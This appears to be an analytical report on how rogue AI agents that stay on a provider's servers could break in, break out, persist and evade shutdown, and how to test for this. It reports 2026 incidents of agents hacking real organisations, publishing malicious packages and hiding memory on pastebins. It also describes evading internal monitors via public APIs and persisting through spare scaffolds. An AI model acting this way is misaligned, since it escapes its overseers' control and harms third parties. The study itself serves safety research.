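# Threat models for rogue agents that never leave their provider's servers

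## What a hosted rogue agent is and what it depends on

A hosted AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by repeatedly querying a language model that runs on somebody else's computers. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the provider. It keeps the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and gives customers or its own staff access to the model's replies. The program that queries the model is called the scaffold, and it can run almost anywhere, including on a laptop, a rented server or the provider's own data centre. Because the scaffold can browse the web, run code and send messages, the agent can act across the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers.

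A hosted agent is rogue when it takes sustained action that neither its provider nor its operator (the person or organisation that set it running) authorised. Much writing on AI systems that escape human control concerns weight exfiltration, in which a person or an AI system copies the model's weights out of the provider's control. Whoever holds the copy can run the model without the provider. A hosted rogue agent has no such copy, so every step it takes needs a new reply from the provider, which could refuse to send one. What follows examines how much this dependence limits the agent in practice.

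### How the loop works

Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research* describes an agent as running on three servers. The inference server holds the model's weights and generates replies to incoming text. The scaffold server keeps the agent's history and determines what to do with each reply. The execution server runs the code the agent writes. In small set-ups, the scaffold and execution servers often share one computer, but the inference server is nearly always separate.

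Suppose a user asks an agent to find a cheap server and put a website on it. The scaffold combines the request with its standing instructions and any notes from earlier work, then sends everything through the API, the interface through which outside software sends text to a hosted model and receives its replies. The model's reply may contain a command in an agreed format, such as one to open a page or run a line of code. The scaffold extracts the command and passes it to the execution machine. The result, perhaps a price list or an error message, returns to the scaffold, which adds it to the history and sends the updated history to the model. The cycle repeats until a reply marks the task as finished or the agent can get no further. *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport's sceptical essay on such systems, summarises the cycle as "Ask → Act → Report".

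The model returns only text, and the scaffold turns some of that text into actions. Redwood Research identifies the point between reply and action as the natural place for a safety check. The scaffold can use a second, more trusted model to check whether a command looks safe, and then run the command, hold it for a human or discard it. This works only while the agent runs in a scaffold that a trustworthy person wrote. An agent that has set up a new scaffold on another machine can leave the check out, and then the only checks on the model's output are those the provider runs on its side of the API.

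The provider holds the weights, the computers that produce replies, and any log it keeps of the text going in and out. The scaffold's code, the memory files, the passwords and keys, and the money can sit anywhere, and an agent can move them in seconds because they are only small files and account balances. Weights are harder to move, and Redwood Research lists the bandwidth needed to get them out among the obstacles to stealing them. An agent that runs its commands on a customer's laptop has no advantage over any other outside hacker in stealing the weights, even though its model runs on the provider's servers.

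A file that an agent writes can cause further actions after the model has stopped replying. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) describes findings that the firm Pillar Security published in July 2026 on four coding tools. In Cursor, a code editor and one of the four, an agent confined to a restricted environment wrote a command into a settings file. The editor, which was not restricted in this way, ran the command after the agent's turn had ended, so cutting off the model at that point would not have prevented this.

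### What "rogue" means here

The word "rogue" suggests malice, and several commentators dislike it for that reason. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) said that agents in an Anthropic case "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do."

The critic is largely right about the cause. Anthropic had hired a firm, Irregular, to help test the hacking skills of its Claude models. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access. According to Miner, the test machines did have access because of a misconfiguration at Irregular and a misunderstanding between the two companies, and Claude reached the live systems of three real organisations. But in one of those incidents Claude eventually identified a system as real and carried on. Nobody had authorised an attack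 on a real company, so the conduct was rogue on the definition used here, even if it began innocently.

The same answer applies to an expert's comment to Scientific American about OpenAI agents that had broken into another company for the answers to a test: "It's not gone rogue. Its way out of it was to cheat, basically." Cheating on that scale is acting without permission, whether or not anything like a wish for freedom lay behind it.

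*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* defines the term more narrowly, as an agent that pursues goals in conflict with its developer's or operator's intent and is capable enough to act on them. That suits the matrix, which treats the agent as an intelligent adversary and maps the steps it might take toward copying itself onto unmonitored computers. But an investigator using this definition has to decide what the agent's goals were, and logs are seldom enough to determine that. Under a definition based on authorisation, the investigator needs to know what instructions and permissions the agent had and what it then did, which can usually be established. This definition covers an agent that misread its task as well as one that schemed. It excludes a criminal's agent that does what the criminal asks, which is misuse, a different problem with some of the same remedies.

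### Four kinds of rogue activity, and which need the weights

Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, sorts incidents by what the AI system does, regardless of motive. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to someone else's system, by technical means or by trickery, as human hackers do every day. Breaking out is leaving the closed environment, or sandbox, meant to contain the agent. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 did both. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October, though he thought they might not be far off.

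An agent doesn't need a copy of its model's weights to break into a system or out of one. It needs only the model's replies and a machine from which to send commands. The word "escape" obscures this. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) uses it for incidents in which the agents' commands reached the internet but the models stayed on their providers' servers.

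Full escape, in the sense of running where the provider can no longer switch the model off, requires model weights, but not necessarily the agent's own. An agent could move its files and instructions to an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. It would then be free of its old provider, but it would be running on a different and probably weaker model.

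In insider infiltration, a rogue agent uses access that an organisation has granted it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) describes the danger for government agencies and contractors, where AI models may have authorised access to classified information and restricted networks. Such an agent can do harm with the permissions it already has, without a copy of its weights. If the organisation is an AI company, though, the agent may be able to access the weights too.

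A hosted agent can therefore attempt everything on Sourbut's list except full escape. What it can do without being caught or stopped depends a good deal on where it starts.

### Three starting points

Most hosted agents run on a customer's account. The customer is in the best position to notice trouble because they can see the scaffold's files, the commands and the bills. They can also stop the agent by killing the process or cancelling the API key, the string of characters that tells the provider which account to charge. But customers do not always monitor their agents, and Newport calls it "spectacularly negligent" for AI companies to give an agent hacking tools and let it run unmonitored for days.

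The provider sees the text that passes through the API and can use a misuse classifier, an automatic filter, to flag or block dangerous requests and replies. It can also set a rate limit, which caps how much text one account may exchange with a model in a given time, or close the account. But it lacks context for that text. *Rogue internal deployments via external APIs*, a post about agents inside AI companies, explains why outside traffic is much harder to police than a company's own. Staff can ask a colleague whether an alarming exchange was a test, but they cannot easily ask a customer, or verify the answer. Customers also care about privacy, which limits how much a human reviewer may read, and reviewing everything closely would be expensive.

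An agent might instead get access to the model through stolen API keys or accounts it opened itself. Its scaffold then runs on a machine that its original operator, who was best placed to notice it, does not watch. The owner of a stolen key may notice only a strange bill, and the provider sees what looks like an ordinary paying customer. The key's owner or the provider can cut the agent off at once, and the hosting company can shut down the machine, but none of them has an obvious reason to look for an agent. Banks, cloud companies and some AI providers require identity checks, often called KYC ("know your customer"), which are meant to make such accounts harder to open.

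The remaining starting point is inside the provider, where staff use agents for research and engineering. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* instead emphasises the absence of the safety measures that should surround the model. It distinguishes external deployments, which need stolen weights, from internal ones, which run in the company's own data centre. Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that an internal deployment can be substantially worse than a theft of weights, because the agent might get far more computing power than it could find outside and could interfere with important work at the company.

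An agent working inside an AI company could write its own agent loop and point it at the company's inference server. Redwood Research thinks basic monitoring on that server should catch blatant attempts. *Rogue internal deployments via external APIs* describes a way around this monitoring. A closely watched agent with sensitive permissions starts a job that describes the situation to the public version of the same model and carries out the instructions it returns. The weights and scaffold stay on the company's computers, but the planning goes through the public API, which the company monitors less closely. A rival company's API would also work. The post's preferred remedy is to inspect the code that internal agents write and, where possible, to keep internet access and sensitive permissions apart. Its author had tried to list every route to a rogue deployment about a year earlier and was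 worried to have missed this one.

In principle, a provider can see and stop everything that happens on its own machines, even if no one is reading the relevant log. When an outside evaluator tests a model, control is split, because the evaluator usually runs the scaffold and the network while the provider runs the model. The Irregular incidents happened under this arrangement. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 past test runs, six of which had reached real organisations. In one, Miner reports, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. The review came too late to protect those systems. Government testers have had the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing had "engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organizations",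 as quoted in Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*.

### Five things the agent must keep

A hosted agent has to keep five things to last more than a session or two, and a different party can take away each one.

| The agent needs | What for | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model | Every new decision | The provider |
| A machine for the scaffold | Running the loop and its tools | The machine's owner or the hosting company |
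| Stored memory | Carrying plans, notes and passwords between sessions | Whoever runs the storage, or finds the files |
| Funds | Paying for replies and servers | Banks, payment firms, the victim of a theft |
| Accounts on outside services | Email, messaging, publishing code, receiving money | Each service separately |

A hosted rogue agent has fewer requirements than one that depends on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the ability to gain resources, create running copies of itself and adapt to obstacles without human help. The hosted agent does not need to find specialised hardware or install a large model on it, because the provider has already done both.

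An agent's starting point determines how many of the five it must obtain for itself. An agent running on a customer's account gets the model, the machine and the money from the customer, and often the email login too. An agent running inside a provider may not have to pay for model access or computing power. Only an agent that leaves its operator has to obtain all five, and it must do so before the operator notices and cancels what it was using.

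Memory looks like the easiest dependency to replace. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked in short-lived sessions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes how they saved their progress between sessions on file-drop services and pastebins, which are websites where anyone can post a block of text. Moody recounts a separate incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. They also made an account whose name looked the same as the administrator's by replacing one Latin "e" with the near-identical Cyrillic letter. This kind of storage is free and requires little or no identification, but anyone who comes across it can read it or raise the alarm.

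Model access is the hardest for the agent to do without. Without the model's replies, the agent still has its files and money but can't take new steps, except through code it has already left running. Closing one account leaves the other four things in place, though, and a working key from another account or another company is enough to restart the loop from the same notes. To stop such an agent for good, a provider has to recognise it when it comes back under a different name.

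## Threat models on paper: what an agent can and cannot do without its weights

Most published threat models for runaway AI agents start with a leaked, stolen or published copy of the weights that the developer no longer controls, and examine how far an agent could get from there. A hosted agent has no such copy, so each step of the argument has to be checked again.

### From ARA to rogue replication

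The idea of autonomous replication and adaptation comes from METR, which was called ARC Evals at the time. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power
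- install its own weights and scaffold on new systems, and improve itself
- recognise that a strategy is failing and adopt another

The METR team deliberately left stealing the weights off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still help to bound the risk after a leak or theft. Below the threshold, even a stolen model could do only a limited amount without human help. Above it, one had to consider what thousands or millions of copies might do with years of running time, including earning money to make more copies and training more capable successors.

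Only the third condition is out of reach for a hosted agent. The agents METR tested were also hosted, since each was a scaffold that called GPT-4 or Claude through an API. Two of the twelve test tasks were to write a new agent on OpenAI's API and to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its machine restarts. These are roughly the forms that reproduction and survival take without weights. Another task was to install GPT-J, an open model, on a rented server, which an agent would have to do to replace its provider. The 2023 agents completed only the easiest tasks.

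AI companies adopted the idea but gave it their own names. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) places ARA beside OpenAI's "model autonomy" and Google DeepMind's "self-proliferation", and notes that all such threat models include self-replication among the core dangerous capabilities. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group Palisade, describes how company policies have since given replication less weight. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at first made autonomous replication a trigger for a stricter tier of safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a "checkpoint", and the 2026 version dropped it from that tier's thresholds. OpenAI moved it from a tracked category to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

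METR's *Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Its scenario has five steps: a model spreads beyond its developer's control, agents running on it gain compute, their numbers grow, they evade shutdown, and they cause large-scale harm.

### The five steps without the weights

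Spread is the step a hosted agent cannot complete. It can copy its scaffold, notes and keys to any machine it can reach, but every copy still sends its queries to the provider. This copying is harder to detect than moving a whole model. Air and colleagues point out that moving a model can be detected through large file transfers (about 119 gigabytes for the largest model they moved), unusual activity on graphics processors, new programs for serving the model, and network scanning. An agent that copies only its scaffold avoids the first three signs.

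An agent without its weights can gain compute more easily, because its scaffold runs on almost any computer. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for a self-copying agent in the wild is probably finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable graphics processors, since few internet-facing machines have such processors. An agent without its weights still needs money, but to buy the model's replies. It has to buy them from its provider, the company with the most reason to refuse, so it must pass for an ordinary customer for as long as it keeps buying.

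Hosted rogue agents could still multiply on a small scale, but probably not on a large one. In the original scenario, each copy earns enough to pay for more copies, and the price and supply of chips limit growth. The larger of the models in the Palisade experiments runs on two data-centre processors that together rent for $5–8 an hour, so a thousand such servers would cost roughly $44–70 million a year, although one server can handle several agents at once. Hosted agents could use their provider's much larger data centres, but their growth would appear in the provider's own accounts as customers, payments and traffic. Ten extra agents would go unnoticed among the real customers, but a million would be a noticeable share of the business. The agents also could not retrain themselves, except through whatever fine-tuning service the provider sells.

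The limit on growth is different inside an AI company, where an agent may not need an account or a payment. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes agents writing malware that infiltrates a developer's infrastructure and leads to "uncontrolled scaling of harmful capabilities on the developer's own servers". The population of agents could become large even though the weights never leave those servers. But the agents would have to take processors from other work, and researchers tend to notice when their jobs stop running.

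Evading shutdown is the step that changes most when an agent doesn't have its weights. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), monitoring API calls and shutting down servers become ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably. Both still work against a hosted agent, so it has to avoid being recognized. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents to the people behind them, relies on the vendor to tie a session to an account and assumes that the vendor is honest and uncompromised. That assumption is reasonable for a customer's agent, but much less so for one that has got into the vendor's own systems.

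A second gap appears when agents belong to many organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "shadow population" of agents that their owner believes it has decommissioned, and argues that no party could enforce a shutdown of the whole population because nobody has authority over all of it. That is too pessimistic if every agent depends on the same provider, which in practice has that authority. If the agents depend on four or five providers, each would have to identify and stop its own share.

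The last step, causing harm, depends least on having the weights. Kinniment and colleagues listed ransomware, blackmail, manipulation and paying people to commit crimes among the "low-tech" threats that a large population could scale up. A single hosted agent can attempt any of these. Without the weights, it can't run undisturbed for years or in enormous numbers, which rules out harms that depend on those conditions, but it can still attempt harms that take only an afternoon.

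### The threat matrix of 2026

*A Loss of Control Threat Matrix for Agentic AI* divides the same ground more finely, into 25 techniques grouped under six tactics. The tactics run roughly in order of escalation, though they can overlap. The matrix follows the format of MITRE ATT&CK, security teams' standard catalogue of attackers' methods.

| Tactic | What the agent is after | What is left of it for a hosted agent |
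|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Knowledge of its own set-up, permissions and monitoring | All of it |
| Defence evasion | Getting past logs, filters and human reviewers | Most of it, but the provider's log of the exchange is usually out of reach |
| Resource acquisition | Money, machines, inside information, human helpers | All of it |
| Exfiltration | Copying out the weights or an organisation's data | The data |
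| Replication | Running on new computers | Copies of the scaffold and subordinate agents, all calling the provider |
| Persistence | Surviving attempts to remove it | Hidden scaffolds and backups, for as long as some model answers them |

About twenty of the 25 techniques need only a model that replies to requests. The matrix also grades each technique by how much of it agents have demonstrated. The grades are "full", "partial", "theoretical" and "proposed", which means that its author suggested the technique without evidence. A hosted agent can use all four techniques graded "full", which are exploring a computer through its command line, finding passwords and keys, gathering an organisation's internal knowledge, and copying out its data. The techniques that would make an agent independent of its provider have lower grades.

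These grades could err in either direction. They rest largely on controlled evaluations, many at least a year old, in which researchers often told the agent to do what they were measuring. A copy's ability to make further copies by itself is graded "theoretical", but Air and colleagues had an open-weight model do this across a chain of four machines in May 2026, against deliberately weak targets. The grades also depend on the assumption that the agent is already set on escaping oversight, and there is less evidence for such a settled aim than for the skills. Air and colleagues also note in their Palisade paper that Britain's AI Security Institute had reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations up to late 2025, even as measured ability rose steeply.

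The matrix lists weight exfiltration as a prerequisite for autonomous replication by closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. This is true by definition if replication means running the same model somewhere else. But if it only requires an agent with the same goals, notes and money to carry on somewhere else, an open-weight model might be enough. The matrix treats "lightweight, proxy versions" of an agent on hijacked machines as a step toward full replication, but a hosted agent could equally stop at that stage.

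### Bounded harm and the reply to it

Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, reports an argument for bounded harm from Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Lee compares a swarm of AI agents with an ordinary botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one attacker's control. A botnet costs its owner little to keep running, whereas a swarm needs models and compute. If the agents run on commercial models, somebody can watch the activity and cut it off. An attacker can avoid this by using open models, but then has to pay for the computers that run them. In both cases, Lee said, defenders have "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

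To get rid of a conventional worm, defenders must repair every infected machine, and many owners never learn that theirs is infected. A hosted agent with scaffolds on a thousand machines stops on all of them when its provider refuses its queries, so the provider only has to notice it once. The provider can then read whatever logs it keeps, work out what the agent was doing, and look for the same pattern elsewhere.

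The reply accepts that the provider can switch the agent off, but disputes how much this limits the harm. Suppose an agent does damage at a rate *r*, and the provider takes a time *d* to notice and a further time *s* to act. The total damage is about *r*(*d* + *s*) + *L*, where *L* is the damage from whatever the agent has left running or handed on. A switch makes *s* short if the provider is willing to use it, but it doesn't change *r* or *d* and barely reduces *L*, so the harm can be very large even if it eventually ends.

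Part of *L* is ordinary debris, such as malicious code, leaked files and money that has already changed hands. The more worrying part is what the agent prepares for later. On this view, the agent has the best model it will ever have while it is hosted, so it spends that time on the hard parts of becoming independent: finding funds, machines, credentials and perhaps people. A weaker model can look after these once they exist. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) reports a scenario that Anthony Aguirre described to the Associated Press. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies. In his scenario, an agent contacts a cloud company and finds a way to run on hardware its developer does not control, where either the agent is paying or those who pay don't know it is there. "They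 can't unplug you," Aguirre said.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) gives reasons to doubt that an agent would want a different model to succeed it. It argues that an agent with a coherent set of goals may consist of more than its weights, perhaps including shared memory, context or a swarm of subordinate agents, so even a perfect copy of the weights might not count as the agent's own escape. The agent's goals might also be indexical, meaning they refer to this very agent and give it no reason to care about a copy. However, if memory and context make up much of what the agent is, moving them to another model preserves more of it than a focus on weights suggests. And an agent that only wants a task finished has no reason to mind which model finishes it.

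### Where the two sides part

These positions differ in their assumptions about how fast an agent can do harm, how fast somebody detects it, whether the provider will shut the agent down, and whether another model can take its place.

The reply has good evidence on speed, though most of it comes from agents that people were directing. The law and policy site Just Security describes a hacking campaign in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 30 organisations. The tools were unsophisticated and openly available, but the pace was new, and no human team could have matched it. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software suppliers to have a global effect. Ortutay cites a precedent from 2024, when one security company's faulty update, with no attacker involved, grounded flights and disrupted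 hospitals around the world. Shutting an agent down an hour after it caused an event like that would not undo the damage.

Detection is harder to settle because either the victim or the provider could notice the agent. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intrusion. The provider could notice suspicious text passing through its API within seconds if a filter catches it, but otherwise might never notice. The bounded-harm argument relies on detection by the provider, so it is strongest against an agent that has to send openly criminal requests. It is weakest when individual requests look like normal work, as they mostly do when an agent is preparing for independence, because customers' agents routinely rent servers, open accounts and install open models.

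A provider loses almost nothing by closing one account, so it will probably be willing to shut down a rogue agent if it knows which account to close. If it knows that a rogue agent is among its customers but not which one, the only certain remedy is to withdraw the model from everyone, and few companies would do that on a suspicion. The choice is harder still when the problem is the model itself. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* asks readers to plan for developers who knowingly keep deploying a model that schemes against them, even though they could shut it down.

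The positions differ most on substitute models, and both have a point. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that fears of an agent appearing all over the world are "completely unrealistic", because the smartest models need massive data centres and very little of the world's computing infrastructure can host them. This is a strong objection for the smartest models. But Thickstun also said that the fears would feel more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems, and Air and colleagues had provided such evidence four months earlier, using models that fit on one or two processors. People already switch to substitute models. According to Sabin, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, said that in a number of cases malicious users moved to open models after running into Claude's safeguards.

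An agent cut off from its model can probably find another to continue with. How much the change sets it back depends on how much worse the new model is at the remaining work. An agent halfway through a difficult intrusion would lose a great deal, while one that only has to renew a server lease and answer emails might lose very little. Developers are also making the change easier for legitimate reasons. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) aims to preserve an agent's identity, memory and code as it moves between models and servers, and acknowledges that the move can weaken the security boundary around the agent.

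The bounded-harm argument is therefore strongest for a customer's agent that needs a frontier model for every difficult step, acts conspicuously and cannot move elsewhere. It is weakest for an agent inside the provider, or for one that works quietly and needs the frontier model only for a while.

### Amodei's warning

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). His reasons were AI's growing part in building its own successors and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face that July. He granted that the attack had hurt nobody and caused minimal economic damage. But he worried that within six to twelve months a more powerful swarm, just as misaligned, could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", possibly costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

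Security specialists mostly objected to the word "entire". Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that such a takeover would be nearly impossible and very expensive because the internet runs on so many different networks and technologies. Dhamani added that the useful question is what "take over" means in practice. Others pointed to the circumstances of the July attack. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, notes that the company had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The swarm Amodei extrapolates from was therefore a hosted one, running with safeguards that its own provider had reduced.

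Amodei's warning does not specify where the models of the future swarm would run, which matters a good deal. Suppose first that they stay on a provider's servers. They could still run a botnet, because the hijacked machines don't need to hold a model. Trend Micro's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 session logs of a Russian-speaking criminal who ran a live botnet through Gemini CLI, a Google tool for working with its hosted Gemini models. The AI migrated the botnet's control system in six minutes, and the man did about 11% of the work himself. A capable hosted swarm might build something much bigger at a similar pace. If the provider then cut it off, the machines would stay infected and the botnet would persist for a time, but nothing would be left to adapt the malware as defenders took it apart.

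If the swarm has instead taken its weights with it, Thickstun's objection applies. Millions of hijacked phones and office computers are no substitute for a data centre, and the owners of the few sites that could run a frontier model can shut it down if they realise what they are hosting. A swarm running on smaller open-weight models would avoid both problems, but it would be weaker than the one in the warning unless open models improve enough by mid-2027 to do what Amodei expects of frontier models.

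Taken literally, the prediction requires either agents that have both frontier ability and independence from their provider, or a provider that fails to stop its own agents for long enough. The second is easier to believe after July, when some 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack from within the company's own test. It also fits the remedy Amodei put first, which is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. That access would help most if the dangerous swarm starts out on a provider's own machines.

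## Tests of the component skills: compute, money, identity checks and persistence

To find out whether an agent could survive on its own, most evaluators split the task into parts, such as renting a server, raising money and coming back after a restart, and test each part in a closed environment. They could instead release the agent onto the internet, but that would be reckless if it had a real chance of surviving. The most detailed suite of these component tests is *RepliBench*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025.

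If a model fails at a skill that independent survival requires, it probably can't survive independently. A developer can use that failure in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe to release. Success is weaker evidence, because a model that passes every component test may still be unable to survive on its own. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* acknowledges that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try.

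Suppose an agent must complete six steps to survive, and each attempt at a step succeeds 60% of the time. With one try at each step, it completes all six in fewer than one run in twenty (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047). With ten tries at each, it almost always succeeds. A component score therefore means little unless we also know the consequences of failure. An agent that mistypes a command can try again in seconds, but one that sends a bank a clumsy forgery may lose the account and prompt an investigation.

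A failed test is also weaker evidence if the agent can get around the missing skill. AISI derived its components from a version of fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works back through everything that would have to happen first. AISI's unwanted event is an agent that spreads copies of itself, including its weights. Part of that tree doesn't apply if the weights stay on the provider's servers. But a hosted agent also has to keep its access to the provider's model, which the tree doesn't cover.

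### The tests of 2023

Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents for METR in 2023. All four failed the two tasks closest to the hosted case, writing a new agent and making an agent restart automatically. When asked to write a new agent, one gave advice on how to do it, and another tried to run the new program before finishing it.

The restart task required the scaffold to be running again within five minutes of a crash or a server restart. Two agents never started the scheduling service they relied on, and one got stuck trying to contact a hosting company's support desk. The agent built on Claude guessed the wrong location for its own program. It then tested its script with a command that would have killed its own scaffold if METR had not put a dummy scaffold on that machine.

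The agents did little better with money and accounts. None finished setting up a Bitcoin wallet, although one created a wallet but could not work out how to access its credentials. METR supplied ready-made accounts for most tasks because the agents often failed to sign up for web services. In the phishing task, one agent tried to register with two web hosts as "aiassistant@example.com". It gave up on the first because of a security check, and on the second it repeatedly clicked the wrong part of the page.

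These failures were strong evidence that the agents of 2023 could not replicate autonomously, since METR had deliberately chosen easier tasks than that. Its staff had also overruled the models' refusals, so unwillingness doesn't explain the results. Google's technical report *Gemini* (2023) describes tests based on the same work, where agents running on the Pro and Ultra models did not come close to succeeding on most tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues warned that their tests gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and within two years models were doing much of what these agents could not.

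### What RepliBench tests

RepliBench has 20 families of tasks. AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a figure caption. TakeOverBench, an independent site that tracks such scores, also gives 86 on its *RepliBench* page. AISI runs the tasks in a sandbox and, where possible, simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud companies. The families fall into four domains, which matter to different degrees for an agent that doesn't have a copy of its weights.

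| Domain | Example task | What still matters for a hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite defences such as encryption | Nothing, until it wants to leave its provider |
| Obtaining resources | Open an Amazon cloud account; get past an identity check | All of it, if the agent has no operator's money and accounts to use |
| Replicating onto compute | Install copies of the model and agent across a network, and have a copy do the same | Copying the agent, without installing the model |
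| Persistence | Build a command system for a network of machines to a fixed specification | Most of it |

AISI tested seven frontier models in the spring of 2025. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest variants. These scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, pass@10 is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This exceeds 50% once *p* reaches about 6.7%, which means failing about fourteen times out of fifteen. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for tasks that an agent can retry unnoticed, but it greatly overstates the agent's chances when its attempts alert a fraud team.

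The models were best at tasks with well-defined interfaces. They navigated cloud providers' websites, rented machines of the right size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. The three main obstacles AISI named were identity checks, robust and lasting deployments, and the more realistic defences around weights.

The identity check required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity document, good enough to fool a simple automated system. Every model failed. Many tried to draw the card with a basic graphics library, and the results did not look like photographs. Others used image generators or combined the two methods. AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the traditional financial system without human help. It also expected scores on this task to improve substantially, because better image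 generators had come out since it ran the test.

The identity check is still an obstacle for a hosted agent that has left its operator and wants a bank account, but an agent working on a customer's account may already have a card for which somebody else passed the check. An agent could also partly avoid the check by using cryptocurrency, though it would still need a provider that accepts cryptocurrency or somebody to convert it.

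Lasting deployment is harder to judge. In RepliBench's Recursive Replication task, the agent has to get both a set of model weights and the agent script running on a new machine. A hosted agent could skip the weights and copy only a small program, some notes and an API key. A model might therefore fail the task and still be able to do everything a hosted agent needs. The low scores in this domain are good evidence against fully independent replication in early 2025, but much weaker evidence that a hosted agent could not have kept spare scaffolds running.

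The scores also don't measure how well such an agent could pass for an ordinary customer of its provider. The cloud sign-up task covers a little of this. METR's task of writing an agent on OpenAI's API covers the programming but not the deception. *SOCK* (2025), a smaller self-replication benchmark, is even less relevant to staying a customer because its five tasks are built from command-line tools and computer processes.

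### Scores since the spring of 2025

AISI has since published combined results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, without naming the models. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By the summer of 2025, two models exceeded 60%. These figures are average success rates over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than pass@10, so comparing the 60% directly with the spring results understates how well the two models did.

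The pattern across domains had not changed by the third quarter of 2025. The five best models did well at obtaining compute and money, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. AISI reported scores only by domain, so we cannot tell from its results whether newer image generators had made it possible to pass the identity check.

Nobody appears to have published a RepliBench score for the frontier models of 2026. TakeOverBench's highest entry is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, at 68%, and according to the site, thirteen months had passed without an update. The 68% isn't comparable with AISI's 60%, which covers only about half of the families. Models have since improved a great deal at related skills, so the 2025 failures are weak evidence of what current models would fail at.

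Google's safety reports, like Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies, now give replication less weight. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. Replication is not among them. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* adds a level for stealth and situational awareness, which are skills a rogue agent would need, but has no heading for self-proliferation. The first autonomy threat in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is sabotage.

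OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An agent with that skill has less need to rent servers or pass identity checks, because it could take over machines, accounts and keys that other people have already paid for. The Critical rating does not measure whether the agent could keep control of them for weeks, which is a separate skill.

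In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". The company attributed the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The rating covers how the models behave as well as what they can do, and readers can't derive a score for any component skill from it.

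### Inferring replication from the length of tasks

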